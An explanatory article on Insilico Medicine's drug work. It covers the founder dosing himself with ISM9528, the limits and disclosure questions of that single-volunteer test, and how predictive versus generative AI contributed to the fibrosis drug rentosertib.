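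Insilico nominated the molecule in July 2026 and gave it to Zhavoronkov about four months later. He took 25, 45 and 90 mg on three separate days at a clinic in Abu Dhabi, with approval from local health authorities. Staff tested his responses to electric current, ice water and capsaicin, the compound that makes chillies hot. According to Nexithon Technologies, the drug stayed in his blood for a predictable time, but Insilico has published no result on pain relief.

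A test on one healthy volunteer can give an early warning of a bad reaction, but it cannot show that a drug is safe or effective. This test had no placebo, and the volunteer knew what he was taking and ran the company that owned it. Peter Pitts, a former official at the US drug regulator, told the Wall Street Journal that early tests like this can help companies drop failures sooner, but that self-experimentation is risky and cannot replace formal trials. Rentosertib's first phase 1 trial had 78 healthy participants, so reaching "first in human" with one person is a much smaller step than the phrase usually implies.

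The publicity also raised a question of disclosure. The stock exchange announcement of 17 November, issued over Zhavoronkov's name, reported the first human dose without identifying the volunteer. Insilico Medicine's *英矽智能完成ISM9528首次人体临床给药* (2026), released on 3 December, identified the founder as the volunteer in its headline. Trials normally protect participants' privacy, and the company revealed the fact within weeks, but investors would have judged the first announcement differently had they known that the only person tested was the chief executive.

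### Which kind of AI deserves the credit

Rentosertib provides little evidence about chatbots or the large language models behind them. The discovery paper attributes the choice of TNIK to "a predictive artificial intelligence (AI) approach", whereas the later trial paper attributes it to generative AI. According to the review *The Millennia-Long Development of Drugs Associated with the 80-Year-Old Artificial Intelligence Story*, Insilico's target-finding software is partly based on pretrained transformers, the type of neural network that large language models use. Insilico trained its models on patients' molecular data and on text such as scientific reports and trial results. Filters then favoured proteins that a small, patentable molecule could block. Text-processing models therefore helped with the search, but the task was to rank known proteins, which is prediction in the ordinary sense.

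Cancer researchers had already studied TNIK for years, and the AI's contribution was to propose it as a target for lung scarring. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* therefore treats the programme as support for AI-assisted work on "a well-characterized target", which is a narrower conclusion than saying AI can find drugs for any disease.

Generative AI had a clearer role in designing the molecule. Given the structure of the site on TNIK where a drug could attach, the system proposed molecules that would form hydrogen bonds there and fit a water-repelling section into a deep pocket. This is a problem of shape and chemistry, and Insilico had solved it well enough to nominate a candidate in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. When Insilico published the discovery paper in 2024, it used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and its own language models to build a chatbot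 that answered questions about the research. Rentosertib is therefore relevant to a column about generative chemistry but has little bearing on the claim that Llama 3 changed everything.
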